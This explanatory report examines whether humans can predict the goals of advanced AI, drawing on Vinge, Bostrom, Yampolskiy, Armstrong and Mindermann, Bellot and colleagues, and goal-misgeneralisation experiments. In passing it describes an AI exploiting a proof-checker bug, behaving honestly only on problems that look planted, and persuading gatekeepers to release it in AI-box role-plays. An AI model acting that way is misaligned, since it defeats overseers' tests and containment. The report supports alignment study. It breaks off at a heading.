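# Whether humans can predict the goals and preoccupations of very advanced AI

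## What it means to predict the goals of a more capable mind

Predicting the goals of an advanced artificial intelligence means saying in advance what a machine more capable than its makers would try to bring about, and what it would think about when it had no assigned task. Computer scientists, philosophers and a few novelists have worked on versions of this problem since about 1960. Most of them have had in mind a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every cognitive task. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the statistician I. J. Good, who in the 1960s defined an "ultraintelligent machine" in much the same way. Good pointed out that such a machine would also excel at designing machines, so it could build one better than itself.

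Experience with other people is a poor guide to the goals of an advanced AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that all human minds form a small cluster in the space of possible minds. Even an alien would have evolved, he notes, and so might well care about food, injury or offspring. An artificial mind need not care about any of these, and its only aim could conceivably be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The example illustrates the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake.

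From here on, this report uses a more ordinary example. A laboratory trains an AI system to do mathematics and has it prove theorems. A separate program, a proof checker, accepts or rejects each proof.

### How a laboratory makes such a system

The system is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and fixed rules for using them to turn an input into an output. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, engineers run an enormous amount of text through the network, including textbooks and research papers. The network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct one more probable. After a vast number of these adjustments, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, such as a proof or a quarrel between two mathematicians, but it has no settled character yet.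 *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a supplement to a scenario about the next few years of AI, describes the product of this stage as circuitry that simulates authors and can play arbitrary roles.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The examples show a helpful assistant that follows instructions, and in Kokotajlo's account this stage fixes one role in place. The last stage is reinforcement learning. The system attempts a task, a scoring process gives the attempt a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that whatever led to high scores becomes more likely. For the mathematics system, the reward might be 1 when the checker accepts a proof and 0 when it does not. Where no checker exists, human raters or other AI models score the answer, often by comparing it with a written statement of how the system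 should behave. These stages are standard practice, but Kokotajlo's account of them is partly conjecture, especially about what reinforcement learning does to the role that fine-tuning fixed.

Developers have no way to write a goal such as "pursue true theorems" directly into the weights. They do write down the goals they hope for, sometimes at length, but the document affects the weights only through the examples and scores it helps produce. Kokotajlo notes that the document captures the developers' intentions imperfectly and the scores reflect the document imperfectly. A user can type an instruction, and a well-trained system will usually carry it out, but the weights determine how the system interprets and acts on it. If the checker is sound, a system that pursues true theorems earns the same rewards as one that pursues the checker's acceptance.

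### What counts as a goal

An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps to reach another goal. If the mathematics system's final goal is to have proofs accepted, then proving a useful lemma is an instrumental goal, and so is getting more computing time. Bostrom writes that an intelligent agent will routinely revise its instrumental goals in light of new information.

Calling something a disposition or a preoccupation claims less than calling it a goal. A disposition (some papers say "propensity") is a stable tendency to behave in a certain way, such as flattering users or seeking power. If the mathematics system regularly presents a proof as complete when a step is missing, that is a disposition, whatever the cause. A preoccupation is a subject a system keeps returning to when its task does not require it, whether or not it is a goal. Similarly, a person can have a tune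 in their head all day without wanting anything from it.

Saying that a machine has a goal can mean two things. The goal can be a compact description that predicts the machine's behaviour. An observer who has watched the system work on ten thousand conjectures could summarise what it did as "it tries to get proofs accepted" and use that sentence to predict what it will do with the next conjecture. The goal can also be a structure inside the system that causes the behaviour. In this sense, some part of the computation represents a state of affairs, and the system compares its options by how well they would bring it about. Kokotajlo makes nearly the same distinction between "behavioral" and "internally represented" goals, and illustrates it with a company that has a lofty humanitarian mission. Managers justify decisions in meetings by the mission, but the company often behaves as if it first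 discards the options that plainly violate the mission and then picks whichever of the rest brings the most profit, power or prestige.

If a goal is a compact description of a system's behavior, many different descriptions can fit everything observed so far and still predict different behavior in an unfamiliar situation. A goal that is a structure inside the system would be a better basis for forecasts, because it would keep causing behavior in situations nobody has observed, but there may be no such structure. A network could produce excellent proofs through thousands of separate habits without having a goal in this sense, and a forecast of its final goal would then be neither right nor wrong.

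### Four objects of prediction

Much of the disagreement about whether advanced AI is predictable comes from people predicting different things. People could be predicting at least four different things about the mathematics system.

1. The next action: which lemma it will try now.
2. The outcome: whether an accepted proof will exist by the end of the week.
3. The final goal: whether it pursues truth, acceptance by the checker, the approval of its makers, or something nobody has thought of.
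4. The subject of thought: what it would work on, or drift towards, if the laboratory gave it a free week and no conjecture.

Being able to predict one of these does little to help predict the others. The engineers may have no idea which lemma comes next and still be nearly certain that the system will reach a proof, a combination that later writers named Vingean uncertainty. They may also be certain of the proof without knowing the final goal, since all the candidates in the third line lead to the same proof. Knowing the final goal is just as little help in predicting what the system will think about. A system that cared only about accepted proofs might conclude that it was limited by computing time and spend its free week thinking about the electricity market. Another might keep returning to prime numbers because its training text was full of them, although none of its goals depended on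 primes.

*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) offers a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, "even if we know terminal goals of the system" (its final goals). Even if the proof is sound, it does not show that goals are unpredictable, because it covers only specific actions. The paper also surveys what remains predictable.

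### Four grades of failure

A forecast of any of these objects can fail for reasons that differ in how much hope they leave.

The mildest failure of prediction comes from a lack of data. The laboratory may not have released the training examples, or nobody may have watched what the system does without a task. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, observed that good strategists rely on records. Admiral Nelson could be bold because he had judged, from earlier battles, how inexperienced his continental opponents were at sea. A new kind of mind has no comparable record. More observations reduce this problem, provided that the system observed resembles the future one.

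Someone might also have every weight and every training example and still be unable to work out what follows from them, because the calculation takes too much computation. Yampolskiy cites Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility, according to which the only way to learn what some complex programs do is to run them. This severely limits predictions of details, such as the next lemma a system will prove, but it may limit predictions of goals less. Yampolskiy also reports work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change by simple rules, in which processes that were irreducible in detail turned out to be predictable in a coarser description. A final goal, if a system has one, is a coarse fact about it, but the work on automata doesn't establish whether that fact can be computed with little effort.

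Rice's theorem of 1953 sets a harder limit. For any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, no single procedure can take an arbitrary program and always answer correctly whether it has that property. People can still prove things about one program, or about a class of programs built to make proofs easy. The theorem also concerns programs that may run forever. If the mathematics system must answer within a fixed number of steps, and its inputs have a maximum length, one could in principle test every input. There are far too many inputs to do this in practice, but the obstacle is again the amount of computation. Finally, the theorem applies to what a program computes, whereas a goal in the causal sense depends on how the program computes it.

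In the last grade, people could not understand the answer even if someone told them. Yampolskiy takes the term "strong cognitive uncontainability" from the online encyclopedia Arbital, where it describes an agent that wins by means humans did not imagine, could not invent, and would not understand even if they glimpsed them beforehand. The definition is about strategies, but one can extend it to goals. If the mathematics system truthfully reported what it was pursuing, but the report depended on a concept that no human can form, neither more observation nor a faster computer would help people understand it.

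Vinge's essay distinguishes this last failure from a lack of time or computing power. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-equivalent mind running very fast. "Strong superhumanity" is a difference in kind, which he illustrates by asking whether a dog's mind, run at high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would arrive at any human insight. A weakly superhuman mathematician would outpace its observers, but they could still follow each step given time. Only strong superhumanity raises the possibility of goals beyond human understanding. The usual historical analogy, which also appears in Yampolskiy's paper, is that people in the tenth century could not have anticipated the means available in the twentieth. It gives limited support to that possibility, because a child born in the tenth century had the same kind of brain and could presumably have learned twentieth-century physics from a teacher.

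### From Wiener to Yudkowsky

Wiener's article was an early warning, though a modest one by later standards. He wanted to refute the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in. His evidence was a checkers program that reviewed its past games, changed the weight it gave to different features of the board, and could beat its programmer after ten to twenty hours of play and training. Wiener granted that people may be able to understand the elements of any machine's behaviour "sooner or later", but he worried about the delay. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Everyone in this example knows the factory's goal from the start, but they don't foresee its consequences in time.

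Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, went much further in 1993. He expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and called the event the Singularity, a point at which existing models of the world would stop working. He reported that writers who tried to extrapolate past it had come to feel "an opaque wall across the future". This claim covers all four objects. His support for it was thin, as he half admitted. He wrote of what happens a month or two after the event, "I have only analogies to point to", and the analogy he gave was the rise of humankind.

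Five years later the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment critically on the idea, and thirteen did (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). One was Nick Bostrom, whose reply Yampolskiy quotes at length. Bostrom was "not at all sure that Unpredictability would hold" and gave examples of what might be predictable. A superintelligence would probably spread through space in a sphere growing at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If several independent agents competed, some of their behaviour would be predictable from economic reasoning. And since humans would create the first superintelligence, they should be able to influence its values, so a forecaster could start by asking what its creators will value.

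The first two examples predict how agents will behave, and they need only rough assumptions about what the agents want. The third predicts final goals, so it works only if the creators succeed in giving the system the values they intend. That is a lot to assume when their method shapes goals indirectly, through examples and scores.

In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list where the discussion continued, Vinge (1998) reduced his claim to two points: that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson (1998), in a post of the same title from the same discussion, said he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", which left a dispute about degree.

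Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, discussed this question in three blog posts on consecutive days in October 2008. The first, *Expected Creative Surprises*, distinguishes the unpredictability of an intelligent agent from that of a random number generator. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Yudkowsky describes "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". Someone facing a far better chess player cannot predict the opponent's next move but can be confident of losing. That confidence depends on knowing what the opponent is trying to do, which is easy in chess.

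Bostrom's 2012 paper lists three grounds for predicting the goals of minds whose aims are not set by the rules of a game. First, if designers are competent enough to make a system stably pursue a chosen goal, observers who know what the designers want know the system's goal. Second, certain instrumental goals serve almost any final goal, so an observer may foresee them while knowing next to nothing about the final one. Third, a mind may inherit its motives, as a detailed digital copy of a particular human brain might keep that person's motives. The mathematics system is not a copy of a brain, but it has absorbed an immense amount of human writing about what people want, a kind of inheritance that the 2012 list does not include.

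## Predicting actions from goals, and goals from actions

### A stronger player's moves

An amateur sits down to play chess against a program, and the usual rating system puts the program 800 points ahead. The system turns a rating lead D into an expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For D = 800, this gives 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Over a hundred games, the program should drop about one point, which means one loss or two draws. The amateur can therefore be nearly certain of the result before a game starts.

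The amateur knows far less about the moves. Suppose the game lasts 40 turns and the amateur can narrow the program's choice on each turn to three plausible moves. The program could then play any of 3^40, or about 1.2 × 10^19, sequences of moves. Even a forecaster who predicted the program's move correctly nine times out of ten would get all 40 right in only about 1.5 per cent of games. That forecaster could be 99 per cent sure of the winner and 98.5 per cent sure that their own list of moves contained a mistake, a combination called Vingean uncertainty.

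A long series of coin tosses is also hard to predict in full, so the low odds of naming every move do not by themselves show anything special about intelligence. But the amateur cannot get from predicting nine moves in ten to predicting all ten, because anyone who could name every move the program was about to make could play those moves and do as well as the program, and the amateur cannot play that well. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this argument to games too complicated for perfect play and to forecasters working without a machine.

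A reader of that entry objected that a person could learn the program's exact next move by carrying out its instructions with pencil and paper. This is right in principle, but if the program examines a million positions a second and the person needs a minute for each, one second of the program's search would take the person almost two years. The amateur's ignorance of the moves therefore comes from too little computation, and nothing about the moves is beyond human understanding.

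A random player could choose its moves using the amateur's own forecasts of the strong program's play. If the amateur gives three moves chances of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, the random player picks among them with those chances. The amateur's forecast of the next move is then the same for both opponents, but the forecast of the result is very different, because the random player will sooner or later pick a move that the amateur rightly thought was bad. When the random player makes the 10 per cent move, the amateur concludes that chance produced a poor move, but when the strong program makes it, the amateur concludes that the move is better than it looked, since the program compared it with the alternatives and chose it.

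An observer's beliefs about the result can go beyond their beliefs about the moves, even though the moves determine the result. *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains this with the chess program Stockfish 17. The rules of chess determine how every possible line of play ends, but no player can see all those endings. A stronger player knows more of them, so an observer who sees an unexpected move from Stockfish learns something new about what the rules imply.

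The amateur is confident because they know what the program is trying to do and have evidence that it is good at doing it. The rating is evidence only of its skill. If the program were trying to lose, an 800-point lead would be an equally good reason to expect it to lose. The engineers who expect a proof from the mathematics system also rely on knowing its goal and having evidence of its skill, though all they know about its goal is that it behaves as if it wanted accepted proofs.

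Designers of a superhuman system must approve the design without knowing the actions it will produce. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky and Herreshoff as saying that designers can instead inspect the design and predict the consequences of running it, or choose among consequences by choosing among designs. Deep Blue's programmers could do this because they wrote the rule the program used to judge positions, but a laboratory that trains a neural network doesn't write such a rule.

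### What Yampolskiy's proof excludes

Yampolskiy turned the argument about copying moves into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions, and so would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

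The weak step in Yampolskiy's proof is the inference that anyone who can predict a system's decisions must be as smart as the system. This holds for a chess player who thinks alone and under time pressure, but not for someone with help. If the laboratory ran an identical copy of the mathematics system one minute ahead of the original, with the same inputs and no randomness, an engineer could predict each lemma by reading it off the copy, without being a great mathematician. The engineer could also predict the system's actions if it announced its plan and stuck to it. The proof needs the condition that the predictor works without a machine, which Yampolskiy does not state.

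The proof also needs the condition about complicated domains, because a person can match a superintelligence on easy decisions without being its equal. A superintelligence asked for the sum of two and two will presumably answer four, and a child can predict this. With both conditions in place, the proof supports the narrower conclusion that no unaided person can predict all the decisions of a superintelligence in domains where people play imperfectly.

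Since the proof concerns only precise and consistent prediction, a forecaster who is right nine times in ten doesn't contradict it, and Yampolskiy grants that statistical forecasts can do better than chance. He suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs. As a simple heuristic, he proposes that surprise is proportional to the difference in intelligence between the observer and the agent. This may be roughly right for a game's moves, but it is wrong for the result, which becomes less surprising as the gap widens. The stronger player's expected score is 0.91 at a rating lead of 400 points and 0.99 at 800 points.

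The proof assumes that the system's final goal is known. Yampolskiy's examples are systems such as Deep Blue and IBM's Watson, a program that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, whose developers knew that it would try to win. The proof does not work for predicting goals, because no contradiction follows from supposing that a person could accurately state a superintelligence's final goal. That person could perhaps adopt the same goal, but would not become any smarter by doing so. A beginner at chess, for example, wants to win just as much as the world champion does.

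Yampolskiy observes that in most real cases people may know a system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". The chess player's confidence about the result would not carry over to such a goal, because very different worlds could count as better. A more capable system would be more likely to reach the world it was aiming for, but observers would still not know which world that was.

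People can rule out some results without knowing an AI's goal. Yampolskiy's survey includes physicist Michael Nielsen's suggestion to exclude futures that would break the laws of physics, and the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents, which even an arbitrarily smart agent should be unable to do. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) adds that no machine, however intelligent, will compute a function that no Turing machine (the standard idealised model of a computer) can compute. These exclusions are probably reliable, but they rule out almost none of the goals that people have worried about.

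### Strategies that nobody imagined

People can fail to foresee an agent's strategies even when the agent is not smarter than they are. An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people cannot imagine all the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives superior intelligence as the classic cause, but adds that a program less competent than people overall can also be uncontainable if it searches a part of the strategy space that they find hard to handle. According to the entry, most anecdotes about algorithms that surprised their makers can be understood this way.

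The mathematics system could easily be like this. It might prove one lemma by checking 40,000 separate cases, which no human would think of trying, and then fail at a problem that a good undergraduate can solve. The engineers could not predict its steps and would have no confidence in its results. Surprising behaviour is therefore weak evidence of superior intelligence, and a record of reaching the same kind of result by surprising routes is much better evidence.

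How much an agent can surprise people also depends on the domain. Tic-tac-toe is so small that both sides can play it perfectly, and even the best possible player could only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, accepts that a fixed tic-tac-toe program can be verified from its source code and is fully controllable. Arbital warns, with a deliberately absurd example, that a program might use its transistors as a radio transmitter, reach the internet, and offer a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. The rules of a game never list every option open to a physical machine. For the mathematics system, a more realistic extra option would be exploiting a bug in the proof checker.

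The strong form of uncontainability, in which people would not understand an agent's strategy even if they saw it, arises when the agent knows facts that they do not. Arbital's example is someone in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. They could understand a plan to run cold river water over nearby surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because they would not know the physics that makes it work. If someone switched the machine on, though, they would feel the room getting colder and could make a good guess at its purpose. An observer can therefore recognise a strategy's purpose from its result without understanding how the strategy works. People usually learn one another's goals this way, but the inference depends on assumptions that are easy to overlook.

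### One policy and three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what an observer can learn about an agent's goals from its behaviour. They were thinking of a machine that watches humans to learn what they want, but the core of their mathematics applies equally to humans watching a machine.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent in terms of a policy, a reward function and a planner. The policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in every situation. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and represents what the agent wants. The planner is whatever turns the reward function into the policy, including all of the agent's biases and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, and so can predict every action. The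 observer's task is to work out which planner and reward function produced that policy.

Take a very small policy for the mathematics system. If it finds a gap in its proof, it reports the gap, and if it finds none, it submits the proof as complete. In each situation it could have done the opposite. Here are three explanations of this policy:

| Explanation | Reward for what it does | Reward for the opposite | How it chooses |
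|---|---|---|---|
| Rational agent | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational agent | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| Agent with no reward | 0 | 0 | Follows the rule whatever the rewards are |

The rational agent wants to be honest about its proofs and is, the anti-rational agent wants to deceive but always acts against its wishes, and the agent with no reward wants nothing. All three behave identically in every situation the policy covers, so observation can't distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann regard all three as degenerate, including the rational one, because its reward function just rewards whatever the system does.

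The problem extends beyond these three explanations. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function, because one can always define a planner that outputs the policy regardless of the reward. So observing behaviour can't rule out any goal unless we assume something about the planner.

Even if an observer can already predict a system's every action, its goal matters when the planner changes. Suppose the laboratory builds a successor with the same reward function and better reasoning. If the rational explanation was correct, the successor will find and report more gaps. If the anti-rational explanation was correct and the better reasoning repairs the planner, the successor will start to hide them. Anyone who predicts a future system's goals by watching a present one has to choose between explanations like these.

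Researchers already knew of other ambiguities in inferring rewards. One is harmless, because adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change what the agent prefers. If the agent is rational, an observer can remove much of the remaining ambiguity by watching it in many different environments, but this doesn't necessarily help when the observer is unsure how rational the agent is. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm with regret, the reward that the best policy would have earned minus the reward that the chosen policy earns. Suppose an assistant tries to serve an agent whose reward function it doesn't know. Using a theorem that Tom Everitt and colleagues published in 2017, they show that, whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. The assistant can't rule out that reward function, because the agent's behaviour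 is consistent with every reward function.

Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the true one. Armstrong and Mindermann define the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest program that describes its planner and reward function. By this measure, every explanation has a counterpart of nearly the same length with the opposite reward and the opposite planner, because "take the lowest" is as short an instruction as "take the highest". The three degenerate explanations in the table also come close to the minimum length, since a few short instructions are enough to construct them from the policy. These results assume a reasonable programming language, because a contrived one could express the true explanation in a single character.

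Armstrong and Mindermann then conjecture that the explanation people would consider reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones. For a human agent, it would have to specify every bias exactly, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This conjecture is the weakest part of the argument. A brain or a large network is itself complicated, so the reasonable explanation could be very long and still be the shortest one available. If the mathematics system chose its actions by comparing them with a goal represented inside it, the shortest description of its behaviour might well include that goal. The same style of argument would also seem to show that simplicity cannot identify the laws of physics, since one can always replace the laws with a list of everything that happens, but few physicists would accept that conclusion.

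This objection does not rule out the mirror image. Only an assumption about the agent can do that, such as the assumption that agents tend to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, and argue that people must share them, since people often agree about what others want and where others act irrationally. They also cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so the assumptions vary even among humans. It seems safe to assume that a highly capable system is competent, and so that a program that wins 98 games in a hundred is not trying to lose. This assumption rules out the anti-rational explanation, but it leaves open every goal that the system's successes served equally well, including truth and the checker's acceptance.

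### When the agent is rational and its reward is known

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, approached the problem from the other side. The three researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, granted the observer a set of generous assumptions and calculated how much uncertainty remained about what the agent would do in a new environment. They assume the following:

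- The agent acts as if it had a world model, meaning a causal model of how its surroundings work. They make no claim about what is physically inside the agent.
- The agent is grounded: in the environment where people have observed it, its beliefs about the effects of each decision are correct.
- The agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to its model.
- The observer can see the utility that the agent is maximising, and has data on the results of every available decision.

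Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. A patient's blood pressure has two possible levels, here called A and B, and the AI tries to make as many patients as possible healthy. Per hundred patients, the data look like this:

| Blood pressure and result | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level A, healthy | 20 | 40 |
| Level A, not healthy | 20 | 0 |
| Level B, healthy | 20 | 20 |
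| Level B, not healthy | 40 | 40 |

A hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which moves everyone's blood pressure to level A. The observer wants to know which treatment the AI will prefer for them. Of the hundred patients, 40 would have been at level A anyway, and the data show that treatment 1 makes all 40 healthy, while treatment 0 makes 20 of them healthy. The other 60 have been observed only at level B. The AI could therefore believe that treatment 1 would make anywhere from 40 to 100 of the hundred patients healthy, and treatment 0 anywhere from 20 to 80.

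The believed advantage of treatment 1 therefore lies between −40 and +80 patients per hundred (−0.4 to 0.8 on the scale from −1 to 1 that Bellot and colleagues use). They give two models that reproduce the table exactly. In one, treatment 1 makes 80 of the new patients healthy and treatment 0 makes 20 healthy. In the other, treatment 1 makes 40 healthy and treatment 0 makes 80 healthy. The AI's past behaviour therefore does not show which treatment it would choose, even if it is perfectly rational and its goal is known.

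The observer would do better if the new situation had been more common in the old data. If 90 of every hundred patients had already been at level A, with the same recovery rates at that level, treatment 1 would make at least 90 healthy and treatment 0 at most 55. The observer could then be sure that the AI would not choose treatment 0. With these recovery rates, the same conclusion holds whenever more than two thirds of the patients were already at level A.

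In the general theorem, too, the observer can rule out a decision if its best case is worse than another decision's worst case. If this holds for no pair of decisions, there are always two models that fit all the data but imply different decisions. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable when the observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable when only one decision is left. Data from more environments tighten the bounds. If the agent knows that something has changed and the observer has no information about how, the bounds widen to −1, and past behaviour is no help in predicting the next decision.

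The paper also weakens the assumptions one at a time. If the probabilities in the AI's beliefs can be off by up to 0.1 in total, the two bounds fall from −0.4 to −0.55 and from −0.8 to −0.88. Another calculation gives the AI a proxy goal, meaning a goal that coincided with the intended one during training but can differ from it afterwards. In this case the AI pursues its own notion of health, which agrees with the official measure for at least 90 per cent of the patients that measure counts as healthy. The bounds are then −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about how the two notions are related, both bounds are −1.

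This last calculation matters most for predicting goals. The bounds are useful only if the observer knows what the agent is maximising, or something that closely tracks it. The mathematics laboratory knows the reward it gave and can record every proof that earned it, but it is trying to find out how the system's own goal relates to that reward. The theorems of Bellot and colleagues take this relationship as an input, so the laboratory cannot use them to find it.

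Even when all the assumptions hold, behaviour doesn't reveal everything an agent believes. Bellot and colleagues ask whether an AI regards its own decisions as fair, meaning that it believes a patient would have done equally well as a member of a different group. Any behaviour is compatible with the AI believing its decisions are perfectly fair, so an observer can never conclude from behaviour alone that it means to be unfair. The observer also cannot conclude that the AI is close to fair. Behaviour reveals somewhat more about how much harm the AI thinks it causes, but the observer can still only put bounds on the amount.

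The medical example also shows that knowing an agent's goal is enough to predict the outcome only if the agent understands the new situation. The amateur can trust the chess program to win because it is competent in the game they are playing. The medical AI was competent with its old patients, but with the new ones it may choose the worse treatment while trying its best to help. A more capable agent would probably have a more accurate model of the new situation, which would make the outcome easier to predict. All these bounds concern evidence from behaviour alone, and evidence about an agent's training or internal states could narrow them.

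### What undecidability leaves open

Some researchers have argued that it is mathematically impossible to know in advance what an advanced AI will do. In a 2021 paper discussed by Fox, Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can in general ensure control over a superintelligence, because a method for doing so would also solve the halting problem. The halting problem is to determine whether a given program will ever finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program.

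A rough version of the argument starts by assuming that a test could always determine correctly whether running a given program would ever cause harm. For any harmless program P, someone could then write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P finishes. The new program would cause harm exactly when P finishes, so testing it would reveal whether P finishes. No procedure can do this for every P, so the test cannot exist.

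This rules out a test that works for every program, including programs written to defeat it. As with Rice's theorem, correct verdicts on particular programs are still possible. Fox points out, for example, that computer scientists have worked out how difficult many particular problems are, although no procedure could do so for every problem. But a laboratory that needs a verdict only on its own system is not guaranteed one, because for some programs the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove either answer.

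Fox also disputes that Rice's theorem applies to containment. The theorem does not cover traits that depend on how a machine works, some of which are easy to check, such as how many internal states a Turing machine has. Fox argues that containment also depends on how a machine works. Two machines might always give the same answers, even though one of them writes a secret into its memory and erases it before replying. Anyone who can watch the memory will learn the secret, so only the other machine is contained. If Fox is right, Rice's theorem does not prove that testing for containment is impossible.

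That doesn't make containment testable. Fox proves that some traits that depend on a machine's workings are also undecidable, and he suspects that containment is one of them. His reason is a set of role-playing experiments in which Yudkowsky, playing a confined AI, persuaded three of five human gatekeepers to release him. These experiments suggest that people are poor at keeping a persuasive agent confined, but they don't show whether a program can test for containment.

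Rice's theorem also does not apply to a goal that is a structure inside the system, and whether a general test for such a goal exists depends on how one defines the structure. To attempt a proof about the mathematics system alone, someone would first have to state its goal in precise mathematical terms, which Fox treats as a separate problem. "Never loses" is precise enough for a tic-tac-toe program, but for the mathematics system the engineers would need an equally precise condition that distinguishes networks that pursue true theorems from networks that pursue the checker's acceptance.

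## How training shapes goals without fixing them

The engineers who built the mathematics system know how it was trained as well as how it behaves. They chose the training examples and the scoring rule, and they can look up every score it received. Even so, they can't safely infer that the system wants valid proofs from the fact that it earned its scores by producing them. An experiment with a simple video game shows how this inference can fail.

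### The coin at the right-hand end

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a game in which a character starts at the left of a level, jumps over obstacles, avoids enemies and collects a coin. The agent's only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. A program generated many different levels so that the agent could not memorise them, but in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then tested the agent on levels with the coin in random places, it still avoided the enemies and cleared the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end.

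The reward was the one the researchers intended, so a badly written reward cannot explain this failure. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" had earned the same score in every training level, so the reward could not steer the agent from one goal to the other. The agent had learned a proxy goal, running right. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from the more familiar failure in which an agent loses its skill in a new setting and does nothing sensible.

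"Run to the right" is a guess about what the agent learned. The coin was always beside a wall in training, so "go to the wall" fitted those levels equally well. To distinguish between these goals, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went straight through every time. Training also used a critic, a component that estimates how much reward each position will lead to. The critic gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall, which the agent ran past. These two parts of the same system had learned different proxies, although they were trained together on the same levels.

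*CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, measured how little the coin mattered. A standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, while a program that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's small advantage could come from being better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues found similar failures in other games. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape. Another agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made keys plentiful, the agent pursued the instrumental goal of collecting keys past the point where it helped. It went out of its way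 to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half were useless.

More varied training can prevent the failure. When just 2 per cent of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the CoinRun agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level, and the agent learned to find coins anywhere. The amount of variety needed differs between tasks. In one of the mazes, where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, the researchers had to spread the cheese over quite a large region before its usual location stopped mattering. Developers also have to think of a distinction before they can add examples that test it. The mathematics engineers can include problems that expose a known bug in the proof checker, but not one they haven't found.

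### The odds before training and after it

Bayes' theorem describes what a training record can teach a forecaster. Let D be the record of what the system did in training, and compare two candidate goals, truth and the checker's acceptance:

P(truth | D) / P(acceptance | D) = [P(D | truth) / P(D | acceptance)] × [P(truth) / P(acceptance)]

The last fraction is the prior odds, or how much more likely this kind of network and training procedure is to produce one goal than the other, judged before looking at the record. Suppose an engineer initially thinks acceptance is four times as likely as truth. If both goals lead to the same proofs, the middle fraction is 1, so the engineer's odds should still be four to one after a million successful proofs.

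Suppose the engineers plant 20 problems that expose a known bug, and the system never uses the bug. A system that pursued truth would never use it, while one that pursued acceptance would use it whenever it noticed it, say half the time. Each problem then doubles the odds in favour of truth, and all 20 multiply them by about a million. But a system whose goal was "acceptance, except on problems that look planted" would also never use the bug if the planted problems were recognisable, so the test does not change the odds between that goal and truth.

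Langosco and colleagues write their definition in this form, as a probability distribution over the goals an agent might be pursuing, and concede that a useful prior is hard to define. They suggest that a proxy might have an advantage because it depends on simpler features than the intended goal, or because it is denser, meaning that the agent gets signs of progress more often. For example, an agent can make progress towards the right at every step but reaches a coin only once per level.

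Kokotajlo uses a version of the cheese maze, in which the cheese is always near the top-right corner, to show how much depends on the prior. Three goals fit the training equally well: getting the cheese, going to the corner and then looking for cheese, or getting cheese in the corner while avoiding it elsewhere. The agent learned the second. Few people would have predicted the third, although nothing in the training ruled it out. Kokotajlo calls predicting which concepts a network will find easy to learn as goals "more an art than a science (if even that)".

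### Counting the goals that fit

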